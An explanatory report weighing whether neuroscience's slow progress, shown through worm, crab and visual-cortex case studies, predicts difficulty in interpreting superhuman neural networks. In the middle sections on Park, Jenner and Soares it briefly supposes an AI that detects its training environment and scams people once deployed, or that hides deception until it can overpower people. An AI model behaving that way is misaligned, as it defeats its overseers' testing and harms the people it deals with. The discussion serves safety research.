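# Slow progress in neuroscience as evidence about interpreting superhuman neural networks

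## What it means to understand a brain or a neural network

Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, especially brains. Mechanistic interpretability (interpretability for short) is research that explains a trained artificial neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. After more than a century of work, neuroscientists still cannot say how most of the brain works. Some people take this as evidence that a superhuman network, meaning an artificial network that outperforms the best people at its task, will probably also go unexplained for a long time. Others answer that researchers can observe every part of an artificial network, alter it exactly and copy it at will, which nobody can do with a brain. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what they would accept as understanding.

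### Neurons, units and weights

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons across small junctions called synapses. When the combined input is strong enough, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down its output fibre to other cells. Neuroscientists usually treat all of a cell's spikes as identical, so a recording reduces to a list of spike times, and any information it carries is in when and how often the cell fires. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Among other things, it leaves out how each cell's output depends on its input. Jonas and Kording (2017) point out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and that neuroscientists had no technique for recovering each cell's input-output behaviour along with its wiring.

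An artificial unit is much simpler. It multiplies each number arriving from other units by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the standard form for a whole layer of units, which amounts to

r = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the constants, f the nonlinear function and r the layer's activations. A weight is thus a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another, and an activation is the value a unit takes on a given input, the rough counterpart of a neuron's firing. The resemblance to brains is partly inherited: early learning rules grew out of work on the perceptron, a brain-inspired model of the 1950s and 60s, and the layered designs that later succeeded on images owe much to studies of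 the primate visual system.

Nobody chooses the weights. They start as random numbers. Suppose the task is to say which digit an image shows. The network produces an answer, a loss function L measures how far the answer is from the correct one, and the training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for any weight or constant, and η sets the size of the step. With only one layer of weights and a squared-error loss, the rule changes the weight from input j to output i in proportion to (target − output) × input, so if output i is too low, the weights from its positive inputs increase. Deeper networks need back-propagation, which carries error information backwards layer by layer to compute the same kind of gradient. The algorithm repeats this over many small random batches of examples and produces a network that classifies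 digits by a method nobody wrote down.

Developers of modern AI design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights.

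Interpretability researchers describe the result in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction across many units (a pattern of activations that can be present to varying degrees). A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as combining edges into curves. Neither term has a firm definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) considers defining a feature as a meaningful property that people can articulate, but finds this unsatisfactory because it excludes features that humans do not understand. His preferred definition, the independent units into which a representation decomposes, avoids that problem but is vaguer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field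 as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework.

### One method in two fields

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers want similar kinds of explanation. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, defines a mechanistic theory in neuroscience as one that explains, in concepts people can understand, what neurons do and how their activity relates to behaviour. Olah compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights correspond to the program and the activations to its memory. The analyst has to work out which parts of memory form variables and what each variable represents.

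Neuroscience and interpretability have also run into the same obstacles. Early interpretability work examined single units, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine", which holds that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. But many units turned out to be polysemantic, responding to several different kinds of feature, and Sharkey and colleagues note that neuroscientists had already found the same in biological neurons. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a pattern of activity as the sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Ba's group at Harvard developed a version for neural recordings, and he says the method later became popular for language models.

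The clearest case of a shared method is what neuroscientists call decoding and machine-learning researchers call probing. The researcher picks a variable, records activity while the variable changes, fits a model that predicts the variable from the activity, and tests the model on new cases. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to brain-imaging studies of the 2000s, and several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016.

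A rat's hippocampus, for example, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* explains that one cell gives a poor estimate of position, but that the estimate improves as researchers record more cells. *Efficient Universal Computing Architectures for Decoding Neural Activity* reports an experiment in which researchers divided a maze track into equal sections and fitted a decoder to recordings from a single run in each direction. The decoder then estimated which section the rat was in from spikes alone while the animal ran the track three more times each way.

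The counterpart in an artificial network comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). The researchers fed names into the Llama-2 language models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the activations at every layer on the last token (a word or piece of a word). For places, the variable was latitude and longitude. If A holds the activations, one row per name, and Y the true coordinates, the linear probe is the matrix P that minimises

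‖Y − AP‖² + λ‖P‖²

The first term penalises wrong coordinates. The second penalises large entries in P, which keeps the probe from fitting noise. Training the probe does not change the language model.

A good score in either experiment shows that the activity carries information about position, but not that the brain or the network uses that information. The standard warning in neuroscience is that a powerful enough decoder could classify objects from activity in the retina, since everything the visual system receives from the eyes passes through there. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) observe in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that this does not make image classification the retina's purpose. The same applies to any system in which each stage depends only on the one before, because a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover from an early stage anything that can be decoded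 from a later one.

This is why researchers often insist on linear probes. A linear probe tests whether a simple readout could extract the variable, which is closer to what the next stage might do. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that categories become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Deeper layers cannot add information about the input, so they must be rearranging it into a more accessible form. But real neurons and network layers also perform nonlinear operations, so a linear probe may miss information they can use.

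To find out whether a system uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by removing or silencing something in the system and checking whether its behaviour changes. This is usually called a "lesion" in brains and an "ablation" in artificial networks. Even a clear effect doesn't establish the mechanism. Ivanova and colleagues give the example that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer hurts performance even if the network processes parts of speech several layers later.

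### Marr's levels and a one-bit adder

This report has not yet defined "mechanism". The usual framework comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

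Jonas and Kording use a one-bit adder, a small circuit inside a microprocessor, to show what understanding at every level looks like. The problem is to add two binary digits. Since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, the circuit needs two outputs, a sum digit and a carry. The algorithm sets the sum to 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the carry to 1 when both are. One standard implementation uses five NAND gates, each built from a few transistors. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

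| A | B | Gate 1 (A, B) | Gate 2 (A, gate 1) | Gate 3 (B, gate 1) | Gate 4: sum (gates 2, 3) | Gate 5: carry (gate 1 twice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The levels are partly independent. An engineer could implement the same algorithm with relays instead of transistors, or solve the same problem with a different algorithm that looks up the four answers in memory.

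Our understanding of language models falls short at the algorithmic level, although at first we seem to understand them at all three levels. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that engineers understand the hardware down to its logic gates, that the software specifies a definite series of matrix multiplications, and that developers chose the training objective. Yet the models show abilities that nobody could predict from these facts. The matrix multiplications take the same form whatever the weights are, so knowing them is like knowing how a processor executes instructions without having read the program. The procedure that answers a particular question is in the weights.

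### Five senses of "understand"

Complete information about a network does not settle what it means to understand it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises this question about artificial networks for which researchers already know the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. At least five answers have been proposed.

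The most modest standard for understanding a system is being able to predict what it will do. Another is being able to repair it, a standard drawn from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Jonas and Kording also discuss replacement, which means describing a part so accurately that a synthetic component could take over its job. Some neuroengineers are attempting this for sensory and memory systems. One can also ask for the algorithm the system uses, in Marr's sense. Many people want an account short enough for a person to hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but can be played unbeatably by following three rules.

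Someone can easily have some of these for the adder without the others. A person who knows only which outputs go with which inputs can predict the circuit perfectly and build a substitute for it. If gate 2 fails and always outputs 1, the adder gives 0 for 1 + 0 and is right in every other case. This person can then tell that something has broken, but not where. A technician with the wiring diagram can find the fault, because 1 + 0 is the only case in which gate 2 should output 0. But the technician may not know that the circuit adds. A pupil who can explain binary addition has both the algorithm and the short account, but could not repair the circuit.

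As a system grows, knowing its procedure becomes more useful than having a list of its inputs and outputs. The list for the one-bit adder has four rows. For two eight-bit numbers it has 65,536, and for two 32-bit numbers about 18 billion billion. The procedure, adding column by column and passing the carry along, hardly gets longer. Olah relies on this difference when he argues that interpretability can succeed where studying a network from the outside cannot, since the weights are a finite description of the network's behaviour on an astronomical number of inputs. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he does not promise that anyone will find a short explanation in the weights.

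Under Sharkey and colleagues' working definition, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely or designing it better. This is fairly generous because either ability is enough. A researcher who can reliably switch off one behaviour by editing the mechanism behind it has understood something, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the network. But the definition depends on what counts as knowledge of mechanisms. If the weights count, every network is already understood, because anyone with a copy can find out what it will do on a given input by running it.

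Lillicrap and Kording start from that situation. Researchers have all the weights and elementary operations and can compute any internal quantity they like, yet neither Lillicrap nor Kording knows anyone who feels they grasp how the processing works. In their view, meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description. Suppose a team documented a large network in ten thousand pages, accurately enough to predict and correct its failures, but no one person could take in the whole document. The team would understand the network by the 2025 definition but not by Lillicrap and Kording's standard.

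## The argument from neuroscience, premise by premise

People usually make the argument from neuroscience in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. After more than a century of work, neuroscientists understand brains only partly.
2. The main cause is the nature of systems like brains, rather than poor access to them.
3. Artificial networks of comparable ability share that nature.
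4. A network that outperforms people is harder to understand than one that merely matches them.
5. Keeping such networks safe takes the kind of understanding that neuroscience lacks, and takes it soon.

If all five hold, interpretability will probably not supply what safety needs in time.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as worded. Even Asterisk's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, whose author hopes AI researchers can still learn from the brain, calls our knowledge of neuroscience "primitive". But people disagree about how much neuroscientists have worked out and how quickly they are making progress.

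The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A science is access-limited if it is slow because researchers cannot measure or manipulate their object well enough. A system is intrinsically hard if people cannot explain it briefly even when they can measure and manipulate everything in it. If neuroscience is only access-limited, its slow progress is weak evidence about artificial networks, where researchers have complete access. The best tests of premise 2 are therefore cases where researchers had full or nearly full access: a microchip, an animal with a known connectome, or an artificial network.

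Premise 3 depends on what makes brains hard to understand. Artificial networks are also large and densely connected, but they don't have the chemistry of living cells. Progress in interpreting large models is a direct test of this premise. Premise 4 depends on whether anyone can explain a network to people when it relies on concepts no person has. Doctors and engineers get useful results from reading or stimulating brains without deeply understanding how they work, which is evidence against premise 5.

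### Park and computational irreducibility

Peter S. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, derives premises 2 and 3 from a single property, computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can reach its future state before the system does, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Park thinks this is why biological systems are hard to predict, and he regards them as plausibly the best available comparison for large networks.

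Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 without doing the additions. Astronomers have a similar shortcut for the Earth's orbit, which they can calculate millions of years ahead. Ecologists mostly lack such shortcuts, for three reasons that Park takes from work on ecological prediction by Beckage and colleagues: it is hard to say in advance which features of an environment will matter, communities of species are complex, and organisms create new conditions as they go. A system can be irreducible even if it follows simple deterministic rules from an exactly known starting point.

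Park thinks the same reasons apply to a brain in its surroundings and to an AI agent in its environment. He offers the Human Brain Project as a warning. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of a brain, and he believes it failed because irreducibility put a hard limit on what it could achieve. He considers the objection that researchers can read a network's internals much more easily than a brain's, but answers that easy access does not remove irreducibility. He therefore expects it to speed up the work only moderately.

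The Human Brain Project is weak support for this theory. In the newspaper report that Park quotes, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called the large-scale simulation "radically premature", and the reporter described how the project's leader had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour. These are complaints about timing and management, either of which can make a project fail whether or not brains are irreducible.

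Irreducibility also limits prediction more than it limits understanding. Beckage and colleagues note that ecologists can often explain in hindsight what they could not have predicted. Similarly, a programmer who wrote every line of a chess program still has to run it to learn its next move, even though she understands the program. So researchers could still discover a network's algorithm even if the network were irreducible.

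### Coarse predictions and the question of pace

Erik Jenner, commenting under Park's post, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it, but denied that safety requires this. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess-playing system, whose moves people cannot predict even though they can predict that it will win. If interpretability researchers found that an unfamiliar network searched through possible continuations and assigned high values to winning positions, they could guess, before it had played a game, that it was a good chess player.

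Jenner imagined a similar discovery about safety. Researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether an AI is still in a training environment, change its output, and see the AI start trying to scam people. He called this unrealistically optimistic but did not see how irreducibility ruled it out.

The AlphaZero example also complicates premise 4. As a chess program gets stronger, people find its individual moves harder to predict but the result of the game easier to predict. Park also quotes a conjecture by Beckage and colleagues that ecological systems become less predictable as they become more complex, but only up to some threshold, which may be low. Nobody has shown that neural networks behave this way, but if they do, a superhuman network might be no less predictable than one at human level.

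Park accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions, but he expects them to be narrow. Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, for example, predicts with unusual precision that most sexually reproducing species will have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, but it covers only one trait among a great many. Another commenter objected that Jenner had tested Park's argument only on dangers researchers can already picture, such as deliberate deception. An AI might instead cause a disaster indirectly, through its interactions with the world, and inspecting its internals would not reveal that. This limits Jenner's reply, because a coarse prediction helps only if somebody has thought of the right question.

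A commenter named Beth said that Park's argument "proves much too much". People are presumably as irreducible as anything Park describes, yet we predict one another quite well by attributing goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and said he had mainly meant that identifying a person's intentions just from access to their brain is difficult. This may well be true, but irreducibility gives little reason to believe it. An intention is something a person has now, so finding it does not require a shortcut for predicting the future. The difficulty is getting from measurements of individual neurons to a description in terms of goals, and Park would need a separate argument that this step is intrinsically hard.

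Another commenter in the thread replied that framing the question as irreducibility makes a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Every science except fundamental physics uses coarse models, and how well they work in unfamiliar conditions ranges from badly in ecology to fairly well in chemistry. Networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to reproduce, as in chemistry. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether the complexity or the reproducibility would matter more.

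Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, questioned Park's inference from the field's record. He thought one high-profile failure was a poor basis for generalising, and that ordinary mismanagement and hype might explain it, though he had no experience of the project. In his view, neuroscientists understand the brain vastly better than they did 20 years ago, and the field is moving at a decent pace for a science, though probably not as fast as AI safety would need on short timelines. He also listed many ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains.

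Park agreed with this description of the pace. He wrote that his main point was that he doubted interpretability research on very large models would progress fast enough. This is a considerable retreat from the post, which describes a hard limit. The argument now depends much less on premise 2 and much more on the word "soon" in premise 5.

A forecast about speed also depends much more on access. Suppose a problem would take neuroscientists 100 years, with 80 spent obtaining measurements and 20 making sense of them. With instant measurements, it would take 20 years. But if obtaining the measurements took only 20 of the 100 years, the problem would still take 80. Park's "moderate" speed-up amounts to a guess that making sense of the data takes most of the time. That could be right, but neither irreducibility nor the Human Brain Project establishes it.

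### Complexity and compression

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a related case without relying on irreducibility. They start from complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. These systems have properties that a few parts alone would lack, so scientists usually study them at a higher level. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up each neuron's contribution.

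Large AI models are complex systems too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is because deep-learning researchers found that more complex systems are more powerful. They add that people often cannot explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. If we can't fully explain our own thinking, they argue, it is ambitious to expect a full explanation of the thinking of a similarly complex AI. They also point out that researchers are only assuming that a network's reasoning consists of processes a human could understand.

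Hendrycks and Hiscott's most concrete argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person could hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, developers could probably have made the model orders of magnitude smaller. Researchers can shorten the description by keeping only the main features, but then they lose the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often where the risks are.

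This is a good argument against a short account of everything a network does, but it is less convincing against a short account of one thing the network does. Language models have learned many facts, such as the capitals of countries, and a description of how a model retrieves a capital does not have to list them all, just as one sentence can explain how to look something up in an encyclopaedia of many volumes. The point about rare cases still applies, because a researcher can know how the retrieval normally works without knowing which unusual question will make it go wrong.

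Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite several interpretability methods that they believe have disappointed, and they want the field to receive fewer resources. But they are not pessimistic about safety. They recommend working from the top down through representation engineering, which means finding and altering patterns of activity across many units without first tracing the circuits behind them. According to the essay, Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and more robust to attack. Some of this still counts as interpretability because it works on a network's internal representations. They mainly object to trying to build up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

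So Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something like premises 2 and 3 and reject premise 5, because they think safety research can make significant progress without mechanistic understanding. Park has a similar view. He prefers simple precautions that do not depend on reading an AI's internals, such as limiting the actions it can take, and he compares safe testing to the highest-security virology laboratories. Jenner objected to relying on tests because a deceptive AI might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm, so researchers would have to fool it into revealing itself.

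### The demand for a mature science

Nate Soares does defend premise 5. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (So8res, 2023), he argues that without a "science of artificial minds" there is little hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI, which roughly means getting it to pursue what we want. His standard for such a science is demanding. Researchers would be able to write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They would also identify strange failures in advance rather than by trial and error.

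Soares gives two reasons why the timing matters. First, understanding how a network works also helps people make it more capable, and he guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in safety. Second, a theory of how AIs think has to hold up the first time an AI could really overpower people. He compares this to testing whether a man would abuse power as dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town, where he knows the townspeople can still remove him. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in many areas but fails at speeds close to that of light.

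The second reason also supports premise 4. On this view, superhuman ability adds difficulty because it puts the network in situations where nobody has tested the theory, even if its internals are no more complicated than before. This is compatible with the AlphaZero example, since we can confidently predict that AlphaZero will win because it has played many games in the same setting the prediction is about.

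In a comment beneath the post, someone who had talked to Soares paraphrased some of his thoughts. The commenter wrote that we can see a network's weights without having mastered its high-level patterns, and that neuroscience has not given us mastery of the human brain's high-level patterns either. The commenter added that nobody had predicted the specific capabilities of AI systems or the specific ways of exploiting them, and that nobody had learned enough from the inside of an AI to write better algorithms by hand. The comment compares this to looking at a program's binary code and recognising standard structures in memory, which is real knowledge but falls well short of understanding the program.

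This analogy describes the current state of understanding, which is a much weaker claim than premise 2. Soares does not think the missing understanding is out of reach. As the commenter put it, "reductionism works", and some sciences that could exist do not exist yet. Engineers can build an aeroplane without understanding everything about birds, because flight depends on simpler principles. Someone who holds this view can blame slow progress in neuroscience on a lack of theory. Researchers who don't know which facts matter can collect data for decades, at increasingly fine resolution, without getting much closer to an explanation.

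### How much slow progress can show

Jenner conceded that the difficulty of understanding the brain is "some evidence" that interpretability will be intractable in the near future. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely slow progress in neuroscience would have been anyway. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Take two rival hypotheses. On A, neuroscience is access-limited, and researchers could explain systems like brains if they had good enough access. On H, such systems are intrinsically hard. Start with even odds. For any piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

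P(H | E) / P(A | E) = [P(H) / P(A)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | A)]

Suppose slow progress has probability 0.90 under A and 0.95 under H. The odds of H against A rise from 1 to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of H rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. Now suppose researchers also get full access to a comparable system and still fail to explain it, an outcome with probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under H. This multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability of H to about 0.81.

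| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under H | Resulting probability of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Slow progress, then failure with full access | 0.2 for the failure | 0.8 for the failure | 0.81 |
| Slow progress, then success with full access | 0.8 for the success | 0.2 for the success | 0.21 |

Slow progress is weak evidence for H because both hypotheses predict it. With poor instruments, neuroscientists would have struggled whether or not brains were intrinsically hard to understand. Even if slow progress were certain under H, the probability of H would rise to only 0.53. Slow progress would support H much more strongly only if a science with such limited access would quite likely have succeeded by now. If the probability of slow progress under A were instead 0.5, for example, the probability of H would rise to 0.66.

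Failure with full access is much more informative, as long as researchers have had time to use that access. The 0.2 in the example assumes they have. A small group's failure after two years is likely under either hypothesis, so it shows little. Ten failures by teams using the same method also don't justify multiplying the odds by four ten times, since one flaw in the method could explain them all.

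A and H can also both be partly true. Brains may be hard to measure and also hard to explain once measured, in which case better instruments would bring real progress at first and then less and less. A third possible cause, M, is that researchers have used poor methods or theories, or run their projects badly. Suppose A, H and M each start with a probability of one third. Suppose also that, under M, slow progress has probability 0.90 and failure with full access has probability 0.7, because better access does not fix a bad method. After both pieces of evidence, H has a probability of about 0.48, M about 0.40 and A about 0.11.

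The failure nearly rules out poor access as the explanation, but it does little to show whether the system is hard to understand or the method is bad. To find out, researchers need to test the method on a system for which they have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how it works. If engineers can already explain a chip's design and the method does not recover that explanation, at least some of the fault is in the method.

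## How far brains are understood

Neuroscientists cannot explain a human brain, which is unsurprising because nobody has mapped one. Small nervous systems are a better test of whether data leads to understanding, because for some of them, researchers now have most of the data they once asked for.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The first animal to have its nervous system mapped was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite (a female that also makes its own sperm) has 302 neurons, and researchers can recognise the same ones from animal to animal. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm in the 1960s because he wanted to see every synapse in an animal with an electron microscope. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Brenner's group made the map. Their room-sized computer, with 64 kilobytes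 of memory, was not powerful enough, so a technician, Eileen Southgate, traced the neurons by hand, writing coloured numbers on large prints of thin slices through the worm. The map took 15 years and appeared in 1986. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

For some behaviours, the map worked as Brenner had hoped. A worm moves forwards when touched on the tail and backwards when touched on the head. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston picked out likely touch cells by their position and structure, killed them with a laser, and found that the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The wiring explains the direction of escape, because the touch cells in the tail feed the circuit for forward movement and those in the head feed the circuit for backward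 movement. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) lists six neurons that promote forward movement and four that promote backward movement.

Most other behaviours, such as finding food, depend on the nerve ring around the worm's throat, which is the closest thing it has to a brain. The map showed no clear circuits there. The neurons are so heavily interconnected that a few steps link almost any two of them. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, counts 46 classes of interneuron (neurons that mainly connect other neurons) and reports that the functions of 26 remain largely unknown. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as unresolved.

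One reason is that wiring seen in electron micrographs shows where two neurons meet, but not whether the first excites or inhibits the second, or how strongly. Researchers can estimate the strength from the size of the synapse, and whether it excites or inhibits from the genes each cell expresses, but these estimates can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate. AFD actually excites AIY because it also releases peptides, small protein-like molecules that act as signals.

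The map also omits each cell's dynamics, meaning how its voltage changes over time in response to input. Most worm neurons respond with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes. The map omits neuromodulators too, which are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. For instance, hermaphrodites normally avoid a certain pheromone, but DiLoreto and colleagues describe how a peptide receptor and input from another sensory neuron can suppress this avoidance by altering gap junctions. The wiring diagram looks the same whether or not the avoidance is suppressed.

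Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing peptides that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped this "wireless" network. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, worm neurons have more wireless connections on average than synaptic ones.

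### Measuring the signals directly

Randi and colleagues tried to measure what the map omits. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried a protein that activates the cell in response to light, an indicator that glows when calcium rises (a sign of activity), and coloured labels for identification. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron with a focused laser for a fraction of a second and recorded calcium in the others. Using 113 worms, they recorded from 186 of the head's 188 neurons and tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. They tested some pairs once and others up to 59 times.

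Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. This is a lower bound on how many pairs respond, since many responded sometimes but too inconsistently to pass. The same pair could respond differently from one trial or animal to the next, occasionally with the opposite sign.

They then asked whether the connectome could have predicted these responses. They built a simulation with strengths taken from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, activated each neuron in turn, and let the signal spread along every path. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly in the worms. But over all pairs, the agreement was very poor, with R² below zero. R² compares a prediction's errors with those of a very simple guess:

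R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A negative value means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than using the connectome. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but remained poor.

Signals that travel outside synapses explain part of the gap. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release peptides in the usual way. Across the atlas, 53 pairs of neurons reliably showed a response in normal worms and reliably showed none in the mutants.

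The wiring may be more useful than these results suggest. The simulation relied on guesses about time scales and cell properties, and wrong guesses would also cause disagreement. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes made them sluggish even when free. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a later preprint by some of the same researchers, describes much better results from the connectome, using a fairly simple model: a noisy linear system with a sparse table of synaptic weights. The Transmitter reports that the researchers restricted the model to connections in the connectome, fitted it to part of the atlas data, and used it to predict the rest. It captured responses even between neurons with no direct synapse. It did badly when they removed the restriction or scrambled the connectome, so the real wiring contributed to its accuracy.

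So wiring and measured activity together can predict a good deal, but it is less clear whether this amounts to understanding. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the model doesn't reveal where the causal relationship comes from. He suggested looking at a part of the system that people already understand fairly well, such as the sensory pathways.

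Missing data is a large part of the difficulty in modelling the worm. The Transmitter's *Whole brain bottom up neuroscience* says existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and researchers collected the wiring, molecular and activity data from different animals. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) proposes to fill the gap by working out how every neuron's output depends on its inputs and internal state, which would involve stimulating neurons both one at a time and in combination.

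There are soon too many combinations of neurons to test them all. The 188 neurons in the worm's head form 17,578 possible pairs, and stimulating one pair every 30 seconds would take about six days. Triples would take more than a year, even without repeating any or varying the worm's state. Researchers therefore need some idea of which combinations matter. Better instruments help, but at some point researchers need better theory.

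### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

Crabs and lobsters grind and filter food in their stomachs, using muscles controlled by a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion. The neurons are large enough to insert electrodes into, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythmic signals in a dish. For decades, researchers have known which cells connect to which and whether each connection excites or inhibits. They have much better access to this circuit than anyone had to the worm's nervous system in 1986.

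Researchers can explain the ganglion's faster rhythm, the pyloric rhythm, quite well. A small group of pacemaker cells fires a burst that inhibits two other kinds of cell. When the burst ends, one kind recovers sooner than the other, so the three groups fire in a fixed order. The cycle repeats about once a second.

It is much harder to say which physical properties a particular animal uses to produce the rhythm. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit, varying the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its cells. Roughly 450,000 produced rhythms within the range measured in real lobsters, and some of these had settings very different from one another. In real animals, some properties of the same identified cell also differ several-fold between individuals.

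Researchers cannot simply average their measurements over many animals, because the average of several working combinations may not work itself. If a rhythm depends on two opposing currents whose product must be close to 4, strengths of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their average, 2.5 and 2.5, has a product of 6.25. When Marder and her colleagues averaged the settings of working versions of a model neuron, the resulting model behaved differently.

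Different neuromodulators make the same ganglion produce different rhythms, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to another. Randi and colleagues describe neuromodulators as selecting connections from a menu of possible circuits. A wiring diagram shows the possible circuits, but researchers have to find out separately which are active.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation here. Physiologists have had good access to every cell in the ganglion for decades and still cannot derive a given animal's activity from a list of its parts. They have more easily explained the ganglion's rhythm at the level Marr called the algorithm, and that explanation holds across animals with different parts.

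### How much of visual cortex is explained

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and neuroscientists have probably studied it more than any other. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that many of its neurons respond to edges at particular angles. In the standard model that grew out of this work, each neuron compares the image with a small template and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function.

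Bruno Olshausen and David Field judged in 2005 that researchers had properly characterised about 40% of the types of neuron in V1, and that models accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16%, which they rounded to a range of 10% to 20% as their estimate of how much of V1's function had been explained. The estimate is rough because it counts uncharacterised neurons as entirely unexplained and treats predicting a neuron's responses as equivalent to explaining what the neuron does.

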